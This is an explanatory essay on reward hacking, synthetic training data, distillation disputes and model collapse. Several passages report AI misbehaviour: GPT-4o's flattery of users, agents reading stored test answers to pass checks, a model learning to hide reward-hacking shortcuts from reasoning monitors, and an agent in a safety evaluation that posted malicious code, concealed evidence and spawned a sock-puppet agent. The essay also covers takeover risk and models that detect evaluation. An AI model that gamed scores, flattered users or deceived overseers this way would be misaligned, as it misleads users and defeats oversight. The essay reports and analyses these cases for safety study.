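Reward hacking means scoring well in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. A model can do this without intending to cheat, because training strengthens whatever behavior scores well, even if the high score comes from a scoring error.

A small calculation shows why a nearly perfect judge can still cause trouble. Suppose a model writes several answers to a question, and a judge scores each one and picks the highest. For 99 in 100 answers, the true quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 9, and the judge scores it correctly. The other one in 100 cites an impressive source that does not exist, and the judge gives it a 10 although its true quality is 2.

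| Answers to choose from | Average score of the chosen answer | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 7.3 | 7.0 |
| 16 | 8.7 | 7.5 |
| 64 | 9.4 | 5.6 |
| 256 | 9.9 | 2.5 |

With fewer answers to choose from, choosing by score works well, and the false source hardly matters. With 256 answers, there is a 92% chance that at least one cites the false source, and an answer that cites it always wins. The judge rates 99% of answers correctly in every row, but choosing from more answers makes its one mistake more likely to decide the result. Reinforcement learning can have the same effect over many steps, because it makes the winning kind of answer more common.

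These numbers are invented, but Gao and colleagues found the same pattern with real models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Asking people to judge quality at every stage would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a "gold-standard" reward model instead. It chose between pairs of answers, and they trained other reward models to predict its choices. They then optimised answers against one of these imitations, both by reinforcement learning and by picking the best of many answers, and tracked both scores. The imitation's score kept rising, while the gold-standard score rose, levelled off and then fell. As *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarises the result, the gold-standard score at first grows with the square root of the distance from the starting model. Going four times as far therefore only doubles the gain, even before the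 score starts to fall.

This explains why developers penalise drift when a reward model gives the scores, as the previous section described. Better reward models also help. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) notes that the gold-standard model was generally much larger than its imitations, to reflect how complicated human preferences are, and that the problem shrank when the imitations were larger or learned from more comparisons. Using a larger model to write the answers improved them overall but left the gap between the two scores about the same. An important limitation is that the "true" quality in this experiment was a score from another model. The experiment shows how an imitation's scores diverge from those of its original, but real people might notice a decline at a different point.

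Not every faulty score produces a rise and a fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a judge that adds the same amount to every score. This makes every score wrong but keeps the answers in the right order, so the highest-scoring answer is still the best one. GRPO would also be unaffected, because it subtracts the group's average, which removes the extra amount. Errors are harmful when they favour a particular kind of answer, and how much harm they do depends on how easily the model can produce that kind.

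### Flattery in GPT-4o

The update that OpenAI withdrew reached all users of GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. It made the model markedly sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI writes that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company began to restore the old version on 28 April.

Among other changes, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. An example shows how this can happen without anyone deciding to reward flattery. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user approval gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If user approval counts for a tenth of the total, the honest answer wins 0.77 to 0.63. If it counts for half,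 the flattering answer wins 0.75 to 0.65. Once approval counts for more than a third, the flattering answer scores higher, and every comparison of this kind trains the model to flatter.

OpenAI's own tests did not stop the release. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, and the company's pre-release tests did not include one for sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users went well, but it measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and a model trained to win approval will do well on those. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company released it anyway because the numbers were good, and later said that this was the wrong call.

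The exact cause is less certain than many retellings suggest. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It said that several changes may have contributed and that user feedback had probably amplified the problem. In its first note, partly reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI attributed the problem to giving too much weight to short-term feedback. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considers any use of thumbs-up data risky because he doubts that anyone understands all the ways it can go wrong. That may be too strict, since a thumbs-down often points to a real fault, as OpenAI says. But a user who has just received a pleasant answer is in a poor position to judge whether it was good for them, which supports Lowe's view.

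### A penalty on the wrong text

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning often mentions a shortcut that the model is about to take. Developers can therefore read the reasoning to look for reward hacking. They may also be tempted to lower the reward whenever the reasoning mentions a shortcut.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which this happened by accident. The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. Open discussion of shortcuts in the model's reasoning, measured by the frequency of words connected with reward hacking, fell by 61% during the run, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. Someone who looked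 only at the reasoning would have wrongly concluded that the penalty was working. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Together, these figures suggest that unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common. If there were 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, the number that went unmentioned would have risen from about 11 to about 46. This is a rough estimate, because the 26% refers to features that tend to go with reward hacking, not proven cases.

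An attempt avoids the penalty if the model solves the task properly or if it takes the shortcut without mentioning it. Both score better than an attempt that mentions the shortcut, so training makes both more likely. On a hard task, leaving out the remark is a much easier change than learning to solve the task properly, so a model can come to do this without any intent to deceive. In a comparable Google run where the scoring had no access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which supports the view that the penalty caused the model to leave them out. Google cites the episode as a reason for not penalising what its models write in their reasoning.

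Penalizing reward hacking during training removes the hacks that developers can detect, but can leave the rest in place.

### How far better checks can go

Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF at OpenAI and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, raised this problem as part of a much larger warning in three lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that he sees "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. He is concerned that training rewards models for getting high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading as they become more capable.

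His example was a Claude-based agent that the UK AI Security Institute had given a challenge in a safety evaluation. According to Field, the agent posted malicious code on the software-sharing site GitHub. When the people who maintained the code stood in its way, it hid evidence of what it had done and created a second agent, which posed as an ordinary user and argued that the change was reasonable. This shows that a current model can deceive people in pursuit of an assigned goal, but establishing whether scoring errors during training were the cause would take experiments on the training itself.

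Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer stop them. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he put the chance of this at "something like a coin flip" within three years if development continues as fast as possible. That estimate depends on much more than reward hacking, so someone can accept his account of how scoring goes wrong and still doubt his timetable. In an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he gave a chance of about one in three that AI far better than people at almost everything will exist within a year if nobody slows down. He also argued that slowing down would have serious downsides because of poor security at AI companies.

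Wahi (2026) argues in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* that the problem can be contained, because most known hacks exploit a specific weakness in the scoring that engineers can repair once they find it. The argument draws on months of running systems in which one model rewrites another's instructions and keeps whichever version scores best. In one system, a model rated software from 1 to 5 and was scored on how close it came to a set of reference ratings. The rewriting model replaced the grading instructions with a meaningless placeholder. The rating model then produced text without any ratings, and the system filled in a 3 for each missing one. Since 3 was near the reference average, the typical error fell from 0.96 points to 0.92, and the system adopted the placeholder as an improvement. In another case, agents passed every test by reading stored answers that they could reach from their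 working environment, although their true pass rate was 68%.

Reward hacking occurred in these systems even though no weights changed, so it can occur wherever a program searches for a higher score. The remedies are mostly simple. A rule against missing ratings would have stopped the empty instructions. Wahi keeps the answers where the agents cannot access them, and lets an AI judge reject a change but not approve one that fails a fixed mechanical check. He also includes test cases that no agent can pass honestly, so a perfect score shows that an agent cheated.

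This is one engineer's report on small sets of tests, and some problems remain unsolved. Wahi still uses an AI judge for questions that have no mechanical check, such as whether a new instruction states a general principle or only fits an example. When that judge rejects a change and explains why, the rewriting model can learn to satisfy the judge instead of fixing the fault. Rewriting an AI judge's grading instructions also had limited success. The judge's agreement with the reference ratings stopped improving over six rounds, and the only reliable gain came from changing the order in which it had to write its output.

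Christiano agrees that such repairs are worth making. According to Patel's introduction to the interview, Christiano thinks fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models. The disagreement is about later generations. The forum post *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* explains that overseeing a system is manageable while a person can read what it did and judge whether it was acceptable, but becomes hard when the system is smarter than its overseers and they have no independent way to find out the truth. A proof checker avoids this difficulty because checking a proof takes far less ability than finding it. Nobody has an equivalent for a long-term economic plan or advice to a government.

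Tests may also become less informative as models get better at recognising them. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's statement that AI systems can notice when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what they believe the evaluator is looking for. It is much harder for a developer to hide from a model that it is being tested than to hide the answers.

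Christiano does not think any single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligent AI under control. Patel describes the hope that AI systems will work out a solution themselves while they are rapidly improving. Someone would then have to judge whether that solution was right, again without an answer key.

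## Synthetic data: how a model can learn from text that models wrote

Developers use judges and verifiers both to give rewards and to choose which model-written text a model trains on. Such text now makes up much of the data used in post-training. Stanford Alpaca, a well-known public collection from 2023, held about 10 million tokens, while OpenThoughts 3, from 2025, held about 10 billion, according to Lambert. He adds that models became good enough to write this material only around the time of GPT-4 and have since largely replaced people as writers of example answers.

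Synthetic data comes in four main kinds, which differ in what they offer the model that trains on them.

| Kind | Example | What adds something new | Is it self-improvement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten texts | A model restates a textbook in several styles | The source text | Yes, if the same model rewrites and learns |
| Distillation | A small model trains on a larger model's answers | The stronger teacher | No |
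| Checked answers | A model trains on its own solutions that match an answer key | The check | Yes, with outside help |
| Invented tasks | A model writes new problems and solves them | Computation, and any check on the answers | Yes, if the same model learns from them |

The last column depends on how self-improvement is defined. The broad definition in Yang and colleagues' survey would include distillation, as long as it ran automatically. *Self-Improvement via Synthetic Data Augmentation* (Kotha, Schmidt and Hashimoto, 2025) describes a purer form, in which the model has neither a more capable model to learn from nor a check specific to the subject. That would exclude a model that trains on solutions marked with an answer key. The table uses a definition between these two. It counts training with an answer key but not distillation, because an answer key supplies only the final answer, "408",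 and the model has to produce the working, whereas a stronger teacher supplies both.

Methods in which a model invents its own tasks need the least outside input. In *The Self-Improvement Paradox*, Sun, Chen and colleagues had a model write its own questions and answers without starting examples or help from another model. A later section covers such methods.

### Distillation and the dispute over Chinese models

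In everyday use, distillation means training one model (the student) on text that a stronger one (the teacher) wrote. In the older, technical sense, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. These probabilities give the student much more information than the single token the teacher wrote.

In a newer version, the student writes the attempt and the teacher scores each token. The token's advantage is the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's. Suppose the student is working out 17 × 4 and gives 68 a probability of 60% and 64 a probability of 30%, while the teacher gives them 90% and 2%. If the student writes 68, the advantage is about +0.4, and if it writes 64, about −2.7. Because each token gets its own score, a correct early step isn't marked down for a later mistake, as it can be when one verdict covers the whole attempt.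 The method requires the teacher's probabilities and, as Lambert notes, usually a shared way of dividing text into tokens, so companies mostly use it within their own families of models. An outsider who sends questions to a commercial chatbot normally gets only its text.

In September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to their joint advisory, the companies extracted billions of tokens from the models, partly through resellers that made the requests hard to trace. The agencies call this the core of the companies' strategy but accept that distillation itself is a legitimate technique. China's Commerce Ministry replied that developers everywhere, including American ones, use it, as Chen and Li (2026) reported in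 *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*.

Distillation is not illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' output to build competing models. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into industry, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one case, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and built 10,750 examples for training one of Alibaba's models. The researchers also warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs.

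A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Settling the dispute would require training the same model with and without the American models' answers.

The agencies allege that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a large amount of output from Claude Fable 5. How much of K3's progress came from that output matters for judging claims of self-improvement. If most of it did, K3 shows how well a model can learn from a teacher, and further progress depends on continued access to better teachers. If most came from Moonshot's own reinforcement learning, progress could continue without them. Distillation can also help reinforcement learning, because distilled answers can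 get a student model to solve a hard problem some of the time, and reinforcement learning can then build on those successes.

The dispute also affects how to read the R1-Zero experiment. DeepSeek says that answers from OpenAI's models got into the base model's training text only by accident, while the agencies allege an organised campaign to train V3 and R1. Not every model on the agencies' list of sources could have been used for the original versions, since the list includes GPT-5, which came out months after R1. Even if the allegation is true, R1-Zero's score rose during reinforcement learning because of scored attempts. But the model that made those attempts would have learned more from other models than the name "Zero" suggests.

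### Why a model's own text can be useful

If nobody selects or changes the text a model writes, training the model on that text teaches it nothing new on average, because everything in the text came from the model's own weights. Suppose a model writes 17 × 4 = 68 in 90% of its solutions and 17 × 4 = 64 in the other 10%. Training moves the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the text, which here are the 90% and 10% it already has. Chance variation between samples can still make the model worse over many rounds, which the next section covers.

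Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) mention a more general form of this objection in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*. The objection rests on the data processing inequality, a theorem which implies that processing data cannot add information about what the data describes. But most methods bring in something from outside the model's weights, such as an answer key, a source text or a teacher.

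Computation can help a model even without new information from outside, because having information is different from being able to use it quickly. The rules of arithmetic determine 17 × 24, but a person who knows the rules still has to work out the answer, and can then remember it. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) describes a similar method, which trains a model to favour complete answers that it already gives a high probability. For example, if two answers have probabilities of 60% and 40%, squaring both and rescaling them to add up to 100% gives 69% and 31%. After training, the model did nearly as well with a single answer as it had before with sixteen candidates, with a gap of at most 0.8 percentage points.

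The same experiment tested whether a larger model would be a better teacher. On two benchmarks, the student gained 10.1 and 15.4 points when it acted as its own teacher, and 8.5 and 9.8 points with a teacher four times its size. The comparison used only one setting of the method, so it doesn't show that self-teaching is better in general, but the student didn't need a stronger model to improve.

This sharpening helps only where the model's most common answer tends to be right. If the model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time, the same calculation raises that to 69%. *Know Thyself, Teach Thyself* (2026) points out that when a model teaches itself, teacher and student often share errors, so their agreement is weak evidence that an answer is correct.

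### STaR, step by step

An answer key can catch such shared errors. STaR (short for "Self-Taught Reasoner"), which trains a model on its own marked solutions, uses one. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, which is tiny by today's standards. In the main experiment, the model answered 9,741 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, such as where people put their grapes just before checking out.

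1. The researchers show the model ten questions with written reasoning and answers, then have it reason through every question in the training set.
2. A program compares each final answer with the key and discards the wrong ones along with their reasoning.
3. The original model trains on the reasoning and answers that remain.
4. The newly trained model attempts all the questions again, and the process repeats until the score stops rising.

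In step 3, the researchers start from the original weights each time, to avoid fitting the model too closely to its own earlier output. Improvement from one round still carries over through the training text, because a better model writes more correct solutions for the next round.

With this loop alone, the model learns nothing from questions it fails. Zelikman and colleagues therefore gave it the right answers to those questions as hints and asked for reasoning that led to them. They then removed the hints and trained the model as if it had found the reasoning unaided. Some current methods also use hints. Lambert describes how Cursor, which makes programming tools, trained its Composer 2.5 model. A judge looks for common bugs in the model's attempts and inserts a hint where it finds a bug. The model then learns to write, without the hint, what it would have written with it.

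GPT-J got 36.6% of the questions right before training. STaR raised this to 68.8% without hints and 72.5% with them. Training the model on the correct answers alone, without any reasoning, gave only 60.0%, so the model's own reasoning added something beyond the answers. The 72.5% nearly matched the 73.0% scored by GPT-3, a model about 30 times larger. These scores may be slightly high, because the researchers reported the best result from the rounds they ran. On school mathematics problems, STaR raised accuracy from 3.1% to 10.7%, a large relative gain, but the model still got nearly nine in ten wrong.

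The method also had the weakness of answer keys, because a lucky guess among the five options was accepted along with its reasoning. Some of the reasoning only asserted that the chosen option fitted the question. When the researchers made the model's sampling more random to collect more correct answers, the model produced more right answers from wrong reasoning, and training on them made it worse. GPT-2, an older model, was too weak to start learning this way, even on arithmetic. Later methods, such as the one in *Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (Costello, Guo and colleagues, 2025), keep the same basic loop.

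### How good the check has to be

Many tasks have no answer key, so answers have to be selected with an imperfect check. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and is right 30% of the time. A strict check and a lenient check both pass 95% of the right answers, but the strict one passes 10% of the wrong answers and the lenient one passes 60%.

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
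| Before any check | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| Kept by the strict check | 285 | 70 | 80% |
| Kept by the lenient check | 285 | 420 | 40% |

Both checks keep the same share of right answers, but most of the text the lenient one keeps is wrong. When wrong answers are common, a check's usefulness depends largely on how many of them it rejects. The quality of the kept text also falls as the questions get harder. If the model is right only 3% of the time, even the strict check keeps 97 wrong answers and about 29 right ones, so only 23% of the kept text is right. A developer who moves to harder questions therefore needs a better check to maintain quality.

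Repeating the process may not help. For example, training might make the model's new answers exactly like the kept set, so that 80% are right. If the check's mistakes are random, a second round raises that share to about 97%. But if the check always gives the same verdict on the same kind of answer, all the wrong answers that passed once will pass again, and the share stays at 80%. Random mistakes are noise and consistent ones are bias, and real checks have some of both.

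In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that how much a model improves by checking its own answers depends largely on the "generation-verification gap", which is roughly how much better the answers are after the model's checking than before. A model that cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones has no gap and gains nothing from selecting among them.

### Why this is close to reinforcement learning

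STaR looks like ordinary training on example texts, but it can also be described as reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Reinforcement learning multiplies each attempt's effect on the weights by a number based on its reward. Here that number is the reward itself, so the model trains on the attempts that reached a right answer and discards the rest. Zelikman and colleagues show this correspondence mathematically and call STaR an approximation to reinforcement learning.

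GRPO, by contrast, also pushes wrong attempts down, because it subtracts the group's average reward. This makes less difference than it seems to, since subtracting a fixed amount from every reward adds the same push to all of the model's attempts. As the example with 68 and 64 showed, training equally on all of a model's own text changes nothing on average. The subtraction mainly makes training less noisy.

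STaR makes one attempt at each question, choosing the most probable token at every step, while GRPO compares several random attempts. STaR also trains repeatedly on the same batch of solutions before collecting new ones, so those solutions become more out of date as the model changes. Despite these differences, a developer who credits a model's improvement to "synthetic data" and another who credits "reinforcement learning" may be describing nearly the same process. In both cases, the important question is what decided which attempts to favour.

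### Varied solutions before reinforcement learning

Developers can also use a model's checked solutions to prepare it for reinforcement learning. In May 2026, RRV and colleagues tested this on a Llama model with 3 billion weights and a set of school mathematics questions. They prompted the model to solve each question in up to 64 ways, such as working backwards or splitting it into simpler problems, following the mathematician George Pólya. For each question and approach, the model wrote 128 attempts. A program kept those with the right answer, and a reward model picked the one that followed the approach best. The researchers trained the Llama model on the chosen solutions and then with GRPO.

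The researchers tested the resulting models on six mathematics benchmarks and counted a problem as solved if at least one of 64 attempts was right.

| Training | Average share of problems solved |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 44.2% |
| STaR first | 45.7% |
| 16 varied solutions per question first | 48.1% |
| 64 varied solutions per question first | 47.6% |

The untrained model solved 46.3% by this measure, so reinforcement learning alone had lowered its chance of finding a solution in 64 attempts. A later section discusses why this can happen. Training on varied solutions to the same question seems to have prevented this drop. With 7,408 training examples in both cases, 16 solutions to each of 463 questions worked better than one solution to each of 7,408 questions.

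Correctness mattered too. When the researchers used varied solutions with wrong answers, the model did worse on all six benchmarks than with reinforcement learning alone. The same model had written both the correct and the incorrect solutions, so this is good evidence that checking the answers helped.

They also compared training on the model's own solutions with training on text from QwQ-32B, a much stronger reasoning model. After reinforcement learning, the model trained on its own varied solutions solved more problems when given 64 attempts at each, and the one trained on QwQ-32B's text was wordier and more repetitive. A stronger model is therefore not always a better source of training text for a small one. The experiment still relied on human-made questions, an answer key and a separate reward model, so it would not meet Kotha and colleagues' strict definition of self-improvement.

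### Rewriting source texts

Kotha and colleagues tested the strict definition by having a Llama model with 8 billion weights rewrite a small collection of texts in different styles, then training the same model on the rewrites. Its performance on QuALITY, a test of questions about those texts, improved by 16.6%, compared with at most 3.5% from training on the originals for the same number of tokens. Performance was still rising after hundreds of rewrites of each text.

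Apart from any mistakes the model introduced, the rewrites added no facts to the originals. They probably helped because a model trained on a fact in only one wording may fail to produce it when a question is worded differently. Yang (2026), in *Continually Self-Improving AI*, likewise turned small collections of text into larger and more varied training data, and found that a model could improve its base training with text it generated itself, without relying on a stronger model.

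Rewriting worked much less well in anatomy. Training on textbooks improved the model's score by at most 1.5%, and training on rewritten textbooks by at most 3.0%. Letting the model look up passages while answering improved it by 12.6%, so the books contained useful information that training had not put into the weights. One explanation that Kotha and colleagues suggest is that the anatomy questions were not written about these textbooks, whereas the QuALITY questions were written about the QuALITY texts themselves.

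They also tested whether a better model writes better training text, as it must if each round of training is to improve the next. For the 8-billion-weight student, replacing a 3-billion-weight writer with an 8-billion one raised performance by 3.8%, but moving up to 70 billion added only 1.2%. Training the writer on the source texts first didn't help. So the model improved by training on rewritten text, but it didn't become noticeably better at rewriting.

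Kim and colleagues tested rewriting in base training, with a much smaller model of 300 million weights and only 200 million tokens of web text. They measured loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The best model without synthetic data had a loss of 3.55, equivalent to giving the actual next token a typical probability of 2.9%. Adding 32 rewrites of each document lowered the loss to 3.41, which raised that probability to about 3.3%. They estimate that the model would have needed 1.48 times as much real text to reach the same loss without the rewrites. More rewrites would probably not have helped much, but turning each document into one very long text, with added explanations linking its parts, raised the estimate to 1.80 times as much real text.

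A stronger model wrote these additions, so distillation may explain part of the gain. Kim and colleagues doubt that it explains all of it, because a student five times larger gained even more from the same writer. If the students were only catching up with the writer, the larger, better student should have gained less. They also cite a result from Kotha and colleagues in which the writer and the student were the same model.

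In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), a 300-million-weight model reached a loss of 3.43 with the help of unselected text from an earlier model of the same size. This is consistent with the argument about 68 and 64, which applies when the same weights continue training. A new model starts from different random weights and makes partly different errors, so learning from the old one has an effect like combining two models. Kim and colleagues found support for this explanation. When they averaged the predictions of many models, the advantage of learning from an earlier model's text disappeared, while the advantage of rewriting remained.

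### How far a teacher can take a student

A student model that only imitates its teacher should improve more slowly as it nears the teacher's level. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found this pattern. With enough data, the student's error settled near the teacher's, regardless of the models' sizes. Once the student had more data than the teacher, training it on the correct labels worked better than distillation.

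A student can also stop improving while its scores are still well below its teacher's. In *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a 70-billion-weight teacher and an 8-billion-weight student on the same examples. With 10,000 examples, distillation improved students by up to 5 points. With all 939,000, the student scored 51.5% with the teacher's help and 51.6% without it, although the teacher scored 66.4%. A different teacher with much broader training brought a gain of about 4 points. The researchers conclude that a teacher helps when it has learned something the student can't easily learn from the data. The remaining gap suggests that the student's size also limited its score.

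The best teacher also depends on the student. In *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a model with 0.6 billion weights got a more useful training signal from its own correct solutions than from larger models, probably because it could not follow their way of reasoning. On one benchmark, a model with 1.7 billion weights did better with a teacher with 8 billion.

The teacher's level also isn't a strict limit on the student's. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) paired one student with 24 teachers during base training and found that even teachers smaller or less trained than the student could help if the training gave their predictions the right weight alongside the real text. Checking the teacher's answers can also raise the limit. If a teacher is right 30% of the time and the strict check from the earlier example selects its answers for the student, 80% of the answers the student trains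 on are right.

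## Model collapse: testing the copy-of-a-copy argument

Model collapse is the loss of variety and accuracy that can occur when developers repeatedly train models on unfiltered model output. It is probably the best-known objection to the idea that AI could improve itself with synthetic data. People often compare it to photocopying. In *Recursive Self-Improvement: Big Lie or Just Wrong?*, the software consultant Matt Heusser (2026) writes that if you "make a copy of a copy of a copy", you eventually lose the quality of the original. He accepts that an AI system could check its work with tools or its own tests, but thinks the photocopy problem would remain.

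The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Each model loses some of what was in its training data.
2. The next model learns only from the previous model's output.
3. Nothing puts the lost material back.
4. Therefore, each model is worse than the one before.

If the premises are true, quality must eventually fall. The first premise, that models lose rare material from their training data, is true. The other two apply to one way of training, which developers can avoid.

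### How a rare expression disappears

Suppose an expression occurs in 1% of human texts and a model learns from a sample of 100 texts. The chance that the sample doesn't contain the expression is 0.99 to the power 100, or about 37%. A model that reproduced the frequencies in its sample exactly would then never write the expression, so a second model trained only on the first one's texts could not learn it. If the expression survives the first round, it faces a similar risk in the next. After ten rounds, the chance that it has disappeared exceeds 80%.

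This happens although nothing in the process favours common expressions. By luck, the rare expression becomes more frequent in some runs and less frequent in others, and its average frequency across runs stays at 1%. But it can recover from a frequency of 0.5% and not from zero. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) shows that such a process must end with a single surviving item. An item's chance of being the survivor equals its original frequency, which is 1% for the rare expression.

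Larger samples slow the process down a lot. With 1,000 texts instead of 100, the chance of losing the expression in the first round falls from 37% to about 1 in 23,000. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that the number of rounds before total collapse grows in proportion to the amount of data. Since there are roughly a quadrillion tokens of public text, they estimate that people could train trillions of models before noticing the start of total collapse. But rare items can disappear much sooner. An expression found in one text in a billion has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of a billion texts, the same chance as the 1% expression has with 100 texts.

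A real language model does more than copy frequencies. It can combine familiar words into an expression it has never seen, so a lost expression may reappear. The same ability lets it produce errors that were not in its training data, which the next model may learn.

### The experiment with the jackrabbits

Shumailov and colleagues tested the argument on OPT-125m, a Meta model with 125 million weights. They first trained it further on Wikipedia articles. The resulting model then wrote a 64-token continuation of each 64-token block in those articles, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. The next generation trained on this dataset and wrote another, and so on. The published examples go up to generation nine.

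The researchers measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, on real Wikipedia text. A perplexity of 20 means the model typically gives the actual next token a probability of 1 in 20, or 5%. When later generations trained on none of the original articles, perplexity rose from 20 to 28, so that probability fell to about 3.6%. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly. Those models made ten passes over their training data instead of five, so the two results aren't strictly comparable.

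The sample outputs look worse than the average scores. The researchers gave each generation a passage about medieval church towers to continue. Generation 0 wrote about churches but confused some dates. Generation 5 produced a long list of languages, and generation 9 wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Yet the model had a perplexity of 115 before it was trained on Wikipedia, so even the later generations had learned much of the task from generated text.

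Later generations increasingly produced text that the original model would have given a very high probability, which fits the idea of lost variety. They also produced some text that the original would never have produced. A photocopier similarly loses fine detail and adds specks.

The set-up made both problems more likely. Nobody checked the generated text or removed bad passages. The software also searched for highly probable continuations instead of sampling at random, which made rare expressions less likely to appear from the start. These choices are reasonable for finding out whether collapse can happen, but companies that train models have little reason to copy them.

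### Keeping the original data

In most of the early experiments, each new dataset replaced the old one. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with adding each new dataset to all the earlier ones. They trained small language models (9 million to 125 million weights) on a collection of simple children's stories. Each model wrote a new collection of the same size, and they trained the next model from scratch. The original stories came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so even the "real" data was synthetic.

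When new stories replaced the old ones, every type of model got steadily worse at predicting the original kind of story. When the stories accumulated, the models stayed as good or improved slightly. Accumulating also gives later models more data, so the researchers ran a third version with equally large datasets containing only new synthetic stories. Those models still got worse, though more slowly. Keeping the original data therefore prevented a decline that a larger quantity of synthetic text only slowed.

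The researchers also proved a result for a much simpler model, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Every round of generated data adds a new random error. If each round's data replaces the last, these errors add up, and after *n* rounds the expected squared error is *n* times that of the first model. If the data accumulates instead, the tenth batch is only a tenth of the total, so it adds a hundredth as much squared error as the first batch did. The expected squared error is then 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + ... times that of the first model, and this sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

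| Models trained so far | Data replaced | Replaced by equally large synthetic datasets | Data accumulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

This undermines the second premise, because the later models learn from the original as well as the copies. But it doesn't show that a model can improve this way. In the calculation, the hundredth model is still 63% worse than the first by this measure, despite a great deal of extra work. The 37% chance from the earlier example also remains, because keeping the original sample cannot restore an expression it never contained.

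Accumulation worked less well with images. When the researchers trained models to generate faces, errors still increased, though much more slowly than with replacement. The models trained on accumulated data preserved major differences between faces but seemed to stop generating glasses and accessories. *Collapse or Thrive*, a 2025 follow-up, confirmed that replacing all the data leads to collapse in three other settings, including further training of a language model.

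Schaeffer and colleagues argue that replacement is unrealistic because nobody deletes the internet after training a model, and leading companies already have large collections of text from before chatbots were common. Schaeffer also worked on the story experiment, so he is partly defending his own work, but the point about deletion is hard to dispute.

### What a check can put back

The copying argument leaves out the information that a check adds. STaR and DeepSeek-R1-Zero both improved considerably by learning from their own attempts, because an answer key or a program determined which attempts to favour. Chen and colleagues therefore treat model collapse as one of the failures caused by weak evaluation, rather than an automatic result of training on model output.

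Even a model's own judgment can help for a while. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, had a Google model with 4 billion weights solve logic puzzles and mark its own solutions. Its accuracy rose from 31.0% to 40.7% after one round of training, 43.3% after two and 44.1% after three. When the second round used the true answers instead, accuracy reached 53.2%. With self-marking, the model improved and then levelled off, rather than declining as the photocopier argument predicts.

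But checking that answers are correct doesn't preserve variety. If a model solves nearly every problem by one method and occasionally uses another, correct solutions by either method will match the answer key, yet the rarer method can still disappear by chance. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, found a related problem in a Llama model trained on accumulated synthetic mathematics questions. The model improved on some topics it already handled well, such as money, but got worse at algebra and scheduling, where it had been weak.

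To fix this, they identified the skills behind a model's failures and had it write new questions that target those skills. They selected questions to which the model gave several plausible answers, and a strong outside model supplied checked answers. For a model with 4 billion weights, the average score on four benchmarks rose from 71.1% to 72.9%, compared with 71.9% after training on human data. The gains are small, and the outside model may have contributed some of its own knowledge. Still, the experiment shows that repeated training on largely synthetic data need not make a model worse.

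### How much human data is enough

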